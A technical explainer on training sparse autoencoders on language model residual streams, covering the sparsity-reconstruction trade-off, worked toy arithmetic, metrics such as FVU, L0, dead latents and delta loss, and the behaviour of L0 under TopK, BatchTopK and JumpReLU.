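# Training sparse autoencoders on language model residual streams: the sparsity-reconstruction trade-off and how to judge convergence

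## Sparse autoencoders and the quantities their training trades off

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It takes one vector, the model's internal state at a single token (a word or piece of a word), and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because these directions often match things a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or references to court cases. Training aims to bring the sum close to the original vector and to use few directions, and these two aims conflict.

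### The residual stream and the trouble with single neurons

This vector often comes from the model's residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear projection and adds its output back to it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but those dimensions carry the results of far more neurons. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

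Reading such a vector one coordinate at a time works badly. Nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. If you rotated the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. Trained transformers still show some tendency to store information along the coordinates, but Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found the coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

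Individual neurons inside a layer are also hard to interpret, though they look more promising because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

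One explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents more features (concepts or properties of the text) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in very small networks, including one trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so this interference causes little error overall. There is also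 room for many overlapping directions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*, even though only *n* can be exactly perpendicular.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about real language models, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats even the premise that features are directions as at best a useful approximation. But if superposition is roughly right, we can look for more directions than there are dimensions and require that a few of them are enough to represent any one token.

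There is some evidence that SAEs can isolate patterns that single neurons do not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but 81% of the tokens on which one hidden unit of their SAE is active. The neuron that correlates best with that unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Their SAE took a layer's neuron activations as input, rather than the residual stream. For the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues report a unit that is active on apostrophes, while the nearest single coordinate is polysemantic.

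### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is a *latent*, a word that keeps the SAE's own unit apart from the *feature* in the language model that the unit may or may not capture. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

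$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

with these symbols:

- $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction.
- $n$ is the number of latents, or the *width* of the SAE, normally much larger than $d$.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix with one row per latent, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one bias per latent.
- $z$ holds the $n$ latent activations. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so a latent is active only if its *pre-activation*, the value before ReLU, is positive.
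- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix whose columns are the latents' directions.
- $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error, and its average over tokens is the mean squared error (MSE). The second is the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the practitioner chooses. Practitioners usually want to keep *L0* small, which is the number of active latents per token, averaged over tokens. But gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, because the count stays constant while an activation shrinks and then jumps when the activation reaches zero. The penalty therefore uses the sum of activations, which changes smoothly as they shrink. Later methods, such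 as TopK and JumpReLU, act on the count more directly.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) still start from almost the same equations in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, then switch to JumpReLU for a suite of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For one of those models, they trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at L0 targets of 80 and 160, so roughly 0.1% to 1% of the latents are active on a typical token.

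Longer decoder directions can lower the sparsity penalty without any gain in sparsity. If every direction doubled in length and every activation halved, the reconstruction would be the same and the penalty would be half as large. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues normalise the directions, and Bricken and colleagues hold them at length one.

The scale of the error term also matters. Bricken's group average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty over latents, whereas the formula above sums both. For a vector of 512 entries, a $\lambda$ copied from one convention to the other is therefore wrong by a factor of 512. Rescaling the inputs also changes the scale of the error. Gao's group scale each activation to length one, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses length $\sqrt{d}$, which makes every squared error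 $d$ times larger than it would be at length one. Raw MSE values from different projects are therefore not directly comparable, so practitioners usually report a normalised error.

### One token through a toy SAE

This example uses an SAE with $d = 3$ inputs and $n = 5$ latents. To keep the arithmetic short, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and each encoder row equals the matching decoder column. The token's activation vector is $x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)$.

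| Latent | Direction | Dot product with $x$ | Encoder bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.20 | −1.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.60 | −1.8 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | −0.2 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 | −0.5 | −0.34 | 0 |

Latents 3 and 4 stay above zero, so L0 on this token is 2. The reconstruction is

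$$\hat{x} = 0.8\,(0,0,1) + 1.8\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (1.08,\ 1.44,\ 0.80)$$

It misses $x$ by (0.12, 0.16, 0.20), a squared error of 0.0144 + 0.0256 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Now remove an active latent. Without latent 3 the reconstruction loses its third coordinate and the squared error goes from 0.08 to 1.04. Without latent 4 it goes to 4.04. In general, if $r = x - \hat{x}$ is what the reconstruction misses, then removing a latent with activation $z_j$ and unit direction $w_j$ changes the squared error by

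$$z_j^2 + 2\,z_j\,(r \cdot w_j)$$

This is positive unless the reconstruction already overshoots along $w_j$ by more than half of $z_j$.

A latent can overshoot, so that removing it lowers the error. With a bias of −1.1 instead of −1.8, latent 2 would be active at 0.5, adding to what latent 4 already contributes to the second coordinate, and the squared error would be 0.17. Removing latent 2 would bring the error back to 0.08. But training discourages such a latent because it makes both terms of the loss worse. Removing most of the latents that remain active in a trained SAE would therefore increase the error, which is why sparsity and accurate reconstruction conflict.

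The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the sparsity penalty against the squared error. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the activations in the table minimise the total loss for these five directions, at 0.08 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.12. Setting latent 3 to 1.0 and latent 4 to 2.0 reconstructs the input perfectly, but the larger activations increase the penalty and bring the loss to 1.20. At $\lambda = 2$ the best code drops latent 3 and shrinks latent 4 to 1.0, which gives an L0 of 1 and a squared error of 2.0. Half of that error comes from the shrinkage, since leaving latent 4 at 2.0 would give an error of 1.0. Gao and colleagues give this bias towards small activations as one reason to abandon the penalty.

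In the toy example, latents 1, 2 and 3 can rebuild $x$ exactly with activations 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0, but the extra directions also allow an exact code with only two active latents, 3 and 4. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector has many exact codes, and the preference for few active latents determines which one is used.

### Why the best trade-off is not the goal

Suppose the toy example had a sixth latent that pointed along $x$. That latent alone, at an activation of about 2.24, would reconstruct $x$ with no error at an L0 of 1. The error and L0 would both be perfect, but the reconstruction would show nothing about how $x$ is composed.

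Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could have latents so dense that every activation has one pointing at it. Such an SAE would reconstruct perfectly but be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would only list vectors, with no parts that recur from one token to another. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches $d$. They conclude that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, and that comparing MSE across widths is unfair because a wider SAE reaches a lower error more easily.

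No single metric has replaced the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a target. Bricken's group tried using the total information in the SAE and its data, but runs with hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones, and the scores did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed. The group instead used several signals together, including manual inspection and the share of tokens on which each latent is active.

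The trade-off still matters because whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct goes unexplained. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) rose from 25 to 40. They also varied the sparsity coefficient and consistently found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no knee, which they take as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. Researchers therefore have to choose the operating point using criteria other than sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

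### How a training run proceeds

Training an SAE starts with a pretrained language model whose weights stay frozen. The model processes ordinary text, which needs no labels, and a hook at the chosen layer copies the activation vector at each token into a buffer. The training loop draws batches of vectors from the buffer and makes one gradient update to the SAE per batch.

The buffer is mainly for shuffling activations. Consecutive tokens come from the same document and resemble one another, so a batch of them would cover very little of what the model represents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes tokens across documents to avoid unstable training, and reports that a buffer of one million tokens gives a reasonably uniform shuffle. Storing all the activations first and shuffling them once would also work, but it takes a lot of disk space. At 4,096 dimensions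 and two bytes per number, a billion activation vectors take up about 8 terabytes, compared with about 8 gigabytes for a buffer of one million.

Bricken and colleagues built a large stored dataset by running 40 million stretches of text through their one-layer model, keeping the vectors for 250 tokens from each, and shuffling the resulting 10 billion vectors together. They found it important not to repeat data. Cunningham's group used far fewer vectors, making one to three passes over 5 to 50 million.

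Training logs usually count steps, which say little until one converts them:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{batch size}$$

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 31,250 updates of 32,000 tokens each, or exactly one billion tokens. Bricken's run took a million updates of 8,192 tokens, or 8.2 billion, which is 32 times as many steps but only about eight times as much data. Batch size matters in the same way for anything else a recipe states in steps. For example, He and colleagues phase in their sparsity penalty over 2,000 steps of 20,480 tokens, about 41 million tokens in total, while the same 2,000 steps at a batch size of 8,192 would cover 16 million.

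The batch size in the formula has to be the total number of tokens behind one optimiser update. The 32,000 tokens in *Beyond Token Scale* are spread over eight parallel processes, so counting only one process would give a batch size eight times too small. The same mistake is possible when a run accumulates gradients over several small batches before each update. If a paper reports both tokens and optimiser steps, dividing the first by the second gives a quick check. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, for example, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. They equate 250 optimiser steps with about 8.2 million tokens, which implies roughly 33,000 tokens per step.

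Anyone training or judging an SAE therefore has to use its error, L0 and token count to answer two questions. The first is whether the error and L0 are a good trade-off for an SAE of that width. The second is whether training on more tokens would lower the error at the same L0. A high error at an L0 of 50 may mean that the method or its settings are poor, in which case more data will not help much, or it may only mean that a sound run stopped early.

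## What to log during training, and how to compute it

We can use error and L0 to judge whether an SAE is good for its width, or whether it is still improving, only if they are comparable across runs and throughout each run. That depends on which tokens are included in each metric and how the error is scaled. The table lists the basic metrics to log. The symbols $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $z$ are defined as in the SAE's equations, $i$ indexes tokens, $j$ indexes latents, $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the sample. The bracket $[z_{ij}>0]$ equals 1 if latent $j$ is active on token $i$ and 0 otherwise.

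| Quantity | Formula | Data | Interval, in training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$ | Training batch and fixed held-out set | 0.5 million (batch), 5 million (held-out) |
| FVU | $\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2 \,/\, \sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2$ | As for MSE | As for MSE |
| L0: mean, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | $\sum_j [z_{ij}>0]$ for each token $i$ | As for MSE | As for MSE |
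| Dead fraction | Share of latents with no activity in the last 10 million tokens | Training stream | 5 million, once 10 million have passed |
| Histogram of log firing frequency | $\log_{10} p_j$, where $p_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [z_{ij}>0]$ | Training stream, 10 million tokens or more | 50 million |
| Delta loss | Next-token loss with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, minus the loss with $x$ | Fixed held-out text | 25 million |

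The intervals are rules of thumb for a run of about a billion tokens, and a shorter run needs shorter ones.

Metrics on the training batch take almost no extra compute, because the SAE has already encoded the batch. But each batch contains different text, so the metrics vary with the text as well as with changes in the SAE. Using a fixed held-out set removes the variation due to text and allows several runs to be compared on the same data.

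*Beyond Token Scale* is a good example to follow. It tracks explained variance (one minus FVU) on the current batch and on a fixed monitor of 262,144 validation tokens, about eight times the size of its training batch. Its plots show the individual readings behind a nine-reading moving average, so both the trend and the noise are visible. The project chooses checkpoints on validation data and keeps separate validation and test sets of about 10 million tokens each. The separate test set is useful because the best of many checkpoints will score slightly better on the data used to select it than on fresh text.

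If a run uses each activation only once, the training and held-out error curves should nearly match, since each batch's error is measured before the SAE trains on it. A growing gap suggests that the run is repeating data.

### Making the error comparable

Raw MSE grows with the square of the activations' length, so it is hard to compare across layers as well as across projects. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models for *Gemma Scope 2*, and report that raw activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and between sites (the points within a layer where activations are read). An MSE of 5 might therefore be excellent at one layer and very poor at another.

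The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the MSE divided by the error of a predictor that always outputs the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means no better than predicting the mean, and values above 1 are possible. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change FVU, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. Gao's group report this ratio as normalised MSE, as does *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the earlier release of SAEs for Gemma 2.

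Some evaluation code uses the same name for a different metric, which divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, then averages the ratios. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 99 from the mean and a squared error of 9.9, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Summing before dividing gives 10.4/100, or 10.4%, while averaging the two ratios gives 30%. The formula in the table sums first, so code that processes a held-out set in batches should accumulate the numerator and denominator separately and divide once at the end. The mean $\mu$ should come from a large fixed sample, because recomputing it for each batch would change the denominator.

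Scaling the inputs before training is a separate step with a separate purpose. McDougall's group divide all activations at a site by one fixed number, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1. This lets them reuse the same hyperparameters at different layers. After training they fold the factor into the SAE's weights, so that users can feed it raw activations. MSE on these scaled inputs is already a relative error, but its baseline is zero rather than the mean. Since

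$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2,$$

the two baselines agree only if the mean activation is zero. If the mean accounts for half of the mean squared norm, a scaled MSE of 0.10 is an FVU of 0.20.

Gao and colleagues instead subtract from each token's activation vector the mean of its own entries, scale the result to unit length, and compute errors on the rescaled vectors. Tokens with long activation vectors then count no more in the average error than tokens with short ones, whereas with a single fixed factor the long vectors dominate the average. The SAE no longer represents the length of the vector, so the code has to restore each token's original length and mean before putting a reconstruction back into the language model.

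FVU isn't a reliable way to compare the quality of SAEs trained on different models. Gao's group found that, with 32 active latents per token, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same normalised error. An SAE for a larger model may therefore have a higher FVU because the model's activations are harder to reconstruct, rather than because the SAE was trained worse.

### Which tokens to leave out

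Lieberum and colleagues exclude padding and start- and end-of-sequence tokens from their training data, and they also mask these tokens when averaging metrics. These tokens carry no text, and padding can make up a large share of a batch. An SAE that reconstructs padding well would therefore get better average metrics without reconstructing text any better.

Extreme activations distort FVU more. Transformers can produce a few activations with norms far above the rest, often at the start of a sequence, and squaring widens the gap. Suppose each sequence has 1,024 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as the others. Its squared distance from the mean is then about 10,000 times that of any other activation, or roughly ten times the total for the other 1,023. An SAE that reconstructs the first activation perfectly but misses 30% of the variance in the others would have an FVU of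 about 2.8%. If it reconstructed the first activation poorly, its FVU would be very high however well it reconstructed the others.

One workable rule is to drop any activation whose norm is more than ten times the median. The cutoff is arbitrary, so every run in a comparison should use the same one, and the log should include the share of tokens it removes. The same mask has to apply to the numerator and denominator of FVU, L0 and the firing counts.

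Computing delta loss requires choosing which positions to replace with reconstructions, as well as which positions to include in the average. An SAE that never trained on the start-of-sequence marker may reconstruct it badly. Every later token can attend to that position, so a bad reconstruction would affect predictions on ordinary text even if the average excluded the marker. Keeping the original activation at masked positions avoids this.

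### L0 and firing frequencies

A mean L0 of 50 could come from 50 active latents on every token, or from 10 on half the tokens and 90 on the other half. Percentiles of the per-token count distinguish these cases. A TopK SAE doesn't need them because it keeps the same number of latents on every token, but the count varies with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, and with BatchTopK, which fixes only the average over a batch. *Beyond Token Scale* also logs the share of inputs with no active latents, which was zero at its selected checkpoints.

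BatchTopK also makes it important to measure L0 on held-out text. During training, BatchTopK normally fixes L0 at the chosen number. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, explains that SAELens saves these SAEs in JumpReLU form so that users can encode a single input without a batch. The saved thresholds may let through more or fewer latents on new text, so the held-out measurement has to use those thresholds.

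The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The frequencies of all latents should add up to the mean L0, which is a useful check that both were computed correctly. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on about one token in 1,300. Individual latents can be far from this average, so a histogram of firing frequencies needs a logarithmic frequency axis. Latents that never fire in the sample have a frequency of zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so they need a separate bin.

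McDougall and colleagues computed their histograms on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. Most latents had low frequencies, with a long tail. Adding a strong penalty on frequently active latents eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. Frequent latents concerned them because these did slightly worse in an automated interpretability test, where a language model writes an explanation of a latent and then uses it to predict which texts activate the latent. But *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, a post that introduces the training library dictionary_learning, suggests that the more interesting features may tend to have higher frequencies. The histogram is therefore better for spotting changes, such as a growing group of latents that are active almost everywhere, than for scoring an SAE.

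The frequency estimates on the left side of the histogram are also the least certain. A latent with frequency $p$ is active about $pN$ times in $N$ tokens. If those activations are independent, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, which is 32% for ten activations.

### How long a silence counts as dead

A latent is dead if it has not been active for some stated number of tokens, $W$. A dead count without $W$ means very little, because a rare but working latent can be silent for a long time by chance. If a latent has firing frequency $p$ and its activations are independent, the probability that it stays silent through the whole window is

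$$(1-p)^W \approx e^{-pW}.$$

| Firing frequency $p$ | Silent through 1 million tokens | Silent through 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 37% | 0.005% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 90% | 37% |

In an SAE with 10,000 healthy latents that each fire once per million tokens, a check on 1 million tokens would report about 3,700 as dead, and a check on 10 million would report fewer than one on average. Gao's group and *Beyond Token Scale* both use 10 million. Even that window misclassifies many latents with a firing frequency of $10^{-7}$, and this matters more as SAEs get wider. With 16 million latents and an L0 of 32, the average frequency is only two in a million, and many latents will be well below it.

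Real text makes the problem worse, because activations come in clusters. A latent for a rare chemical may be active ten times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. If activations arrive in clusters of $m$, the chance that a latent never activates in the window is closer to $e^{-pW/m}$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and clusters of ten, that chance is back to 37% for a 10-million-token window. Shuffling helps only a little, because it spreads a cluster only across the buffer, which in dictionary_learning, for example, holds tokens from a few thousand stretches of text at a time. Logging the dead fraction for more than one window length helps distinguish dead latents from rare ones. If the fraction is much lower for a 50-million-token window than for a 10-million-token one, many of the latents counted as dead in the shorter window are only rare.

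Tracking dead latents requires only one counter per latent, which holds the number of tokens since that latent was last active. Each training step adds the batch size to every counter, then resets the counters of latents that were active in the batch. At 4,096 tokens per batch, a 10-million-token window takes about 2,440 steps to fill, and the dead fraction is meaningless until then.

The fixed monitor is too small for counting inactive latents. A latent that fires on one token in a million would have a 77% chance of never firing in 262,144 tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* therefore uses its monitor for reconstruction but tracks inactivity over the last 10 million tokens of the stream. Once that window had filled, at most 16 of the run's 65,536 latents (under 0.025%) were inactive at any logged step. The run also used an extra loss to revive latents that had not fired for 5 million tokens, so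 the count includes only latents that this loss had failed to revive over at least another 5 million tokens.

### Delta loss and loss recovered

FVU treats all directions in the activation alike, although the language model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Delta loss measures how the SAE's reconstruction affects the model's predictions. The evaluation runs the model on held-out text and records its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. It then repeats the run with the reconstruction in place of the activation and subtracts the original loss from the new one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues found that perplexity on Pythia-70M rose from 25 to 40, which is a delta loss of $\ln(40/25)$, or 0.47 nats per token.

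Lieberum et al. use delta loss as their primary measure of fidelity and compute it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2 million tokens in total. A smaller fixed sample is enough for regular logging, because both losses are computed on the same text and much of the variation cancels in the difference. The code that swaps in the reconstruction is easy to get wrong. A simple test is to replace each activation with itself, which must give a delta loss of zero.

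Gao's group also measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when it runs on the reconstruction. KL divergence is zero only if the predictions are identical, whereas delta loss can hide changes because a worse prediction on one token may cancel a better one on another.

Within a family of similar SAEs, MSE usually tracks delta loss and takes less compute to measure. Gao et al. found a clean power law between the two when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width. But at the same MSE, their TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than SAEs with other activation functions, so comparing methods requires both metrics.

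Delta loss is also hard to compare across sites. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. FVU was roughly similar at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher at the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern on Gemma 3. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the stream, while any one sublayer contributes only a small part of it. If a sublayer supplied 4% of the stream's variance, an FVU of 25% on its output would be an error of about 1% of the stream's variance, compared with 25% for the same FVU on the stream itself.

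To make delta loss easier to interpret, many projects rescale it into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that gives the same loss as zeroing scores 0.

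Using zero ablation as the baseline inflates the scores of SAEs on the residual stream. Zeroing the stream removes the token itself and everything the earlier layers computed about it, so the model can do little better than guess. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If a model's normal loss is 3 nats and zeroing the stream raises it to 11, an SAE with a delta loss of 0.4 scores 95%. If zeroing one MLP output raises the loss only to 3.2, an SAE for that output with a delta loss of 0.1 scores 50%, although it raises the loss by only a quarter as much.

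Gao's group trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this measure. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 10% sounds especially harsh because a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. It is still more informative than the 98.2%, because it compares the damaged model with a working language model rather than with one that has lost its input.

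*GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* makes the same objection to ablation baselines and notes that they made more sense for MLP outputs, where they were first used. Replacing the activation with its mean instead of zero doesn't solve the problem, because, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, this also does far more harm at the residual stream than at a single sublayer. Converting the loss into equivalent compute requires loss curves for the same family of models, which most people training SAEs don't have. They can instead report delta loss in nats next to the model's normal loss, and give $L_{\text{zero}}$ as well if they use loss recovered.

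### What common tools log

SAELens can log metrics to Weights and Biases, a service for tracking training runs. Decode Research's guide lists sparsity, MSE, dead features and explained variance among the logged metrics. The list does not include delta loss, the spread of L0 or a firing-frequency histogram, and the guide gives no window for the dead count. The sample run logs every 30 steps and evaluates at every twentieth log. At 4,096 tokens per step, it logs every 123,000 tokens and evaluates every 2.5 million, which gives 50 evaluations over the 123-million-token run. These are example settings for a very small model, and a run of a billion tokens could use longer intervals.

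For its released SAEs, the dictionary_learning post reports MSE, the sum of latent activations, L0, the percentage of latents alive and the percentage of loss recovered. Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model, but the list lacks FVU and the spread of L0. Readers also need the token window used to compute the percentage alive and the baseline used to compute the loss recovered.

Older configurations can leave the units of the dead-feature window unclear. An example for GPT-2 small in *mats sae training*, a fork of the codebase that preceded SAELens, sets the window to 5,000 with a batch size of 4,096. If the window counts training steps, it covers about 20 million tokens. A larger batch would then make it cover more tokens, which could lower the dead fraction even if the latents did not change.

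## Setting the sparsity target and holding it during training

A log of L0 shows whether a run has reached its target sparsity, but the training method determines how hard that target is to reach. Some methods apply a fixed penalty for each active latent, and L0 settles where activating another latent would no longer reduce the error by enough to offset the penalty. Others fix the number of active latents and let the effective penalty vary. *Priors in Time* (2025) formalizes the second approach, treating TopK as equivalent to a separate sparsity multiplier for each token and BatchTopK as equivalent to one multiplier for the whole batch.

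| Method | What the user sets | L0 during training | What can shift L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Floats | Input scale, layer, width, run length |
| TopK | $k$ | $k$ on every token | Almost nothing |
| BatchTopK | $k$ | $k$ on average in each batch | The threshold used at inference |
| JumpReLU, linear L0 penalty | $\lambda$, bandwidth, initial threshold | Floats, often falling slowly | As for L1, plus slow thresholds |
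| JumpReLU, quadratic L0 penalty | Target L0, $\lambda$, bandwidth, initial threshold | Moves towards the target | A weak $\lambda$, noise, other penalties |

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The classic loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations. To see what $\lambda$ does, take one latent with a unit-length direction and hold the others fixed. Let $a$ be the activation that would minimise the squared error alone. Up to a constant, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, and its minimum is at

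$$z = \max(0,\ a - \lambda/2).$$

A latent whose activation would be below $\lambda/2$ without the penalty therefore switches off, and every latent that stays on loses $\lambda/2$ from its activation. This loss is called shrinkage. In the toy SAE at $\lambda = 0.4$, it reduced the activations of latents 3 and 4 from 1.0 and 2.0 to 0.8 and 1.8. Because $\lambda$ controls both effects, raising it to get a sparser code also increases shrinkage.

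*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) measures shrinkage with a ratio $\gamma$, which is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and below 1 if they are systematically too short. With an L1 penalty, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ rose. Scaling the activations back up after training only partly fixes this, because the penalty can also worsen the encoder and decoder directions. The paper's Gated SAE applies the penalty only to the part of the encoder that selects the active latents. This brought $\gamma$ close to 1, but each update took up to 50% more compute. Decode Research now labels both L1 and Gated SAEs as legacy methods.

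Under an L1 penalty, L0 usually falls steeply at first and then drifts. The drift can continue long after the coefficient has stopped changing, because the latents' directions are still improving, which changes how much error each latent removes.

### TopK

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

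The loss is only the squared error, so nothing shrinks the activations. The user sets $k$ to the target L0, and L0 stays at that value throughout training, on both training and held-out text. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which would lower L0 by removing any negative values among the top $k$, but they report that these values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$.

Large runs may use an approximate search for the top $k$ values because an exact search is slow. McDougall and colleagues had good results with settings that guarantee an expected overlap of 75% to 97.5% with the true top $k$. The approximation changes which latents are active, but not how many.

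Because $k$ is fixed, a start-of-sequence marker gets as many latents as a word in the middle of a technical argument.

### BatchTopK and its inference threshold

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the sparsity limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of $B$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The start-of-sequence marker accounted for a peak at the low end of the distribution.

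Because all tokens in a batch share one budget of active latents, tokens excluded from the logged L0 can still affect it. For example, if $k$ is 50 and 10% of the batch is padding with one active latent per token, the other tokens average $(50 - 0.1)/0.9$, or about 55. Removing padding before the selection step avoids this.

For inference, Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection step with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation that survived:

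$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\big]$$

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise estimates one threshold from training statistics. McDougall and colleagues describe a variant that gives each latent its own threshold, chosen to match the quantiles of that latent's activations during training.

With a fixed threshold, L0 can vary again. The next example uses $k = 2$, batches of three tokens, and a threshold of 0.45, which is an average over many training batches.

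| Batch | Token | Four largest pre-activations | Active with BatchTopK | Active with $\theta = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training text | B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training text | C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| New text | D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| New text | E | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| New text | F | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

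On the training text, both rules give an L0 of 2. On the new text, BatchTopK would still give 2, but the saved SAE gives 3.

A change of text is only one possible cause. If the threshold is a running average that still includes steps from when $k$ was larger, it will be too low and L0 will be too high. If the user scales the inputs differently from the training code, the fixed threshold will no longer match the scale of the pre-activations.

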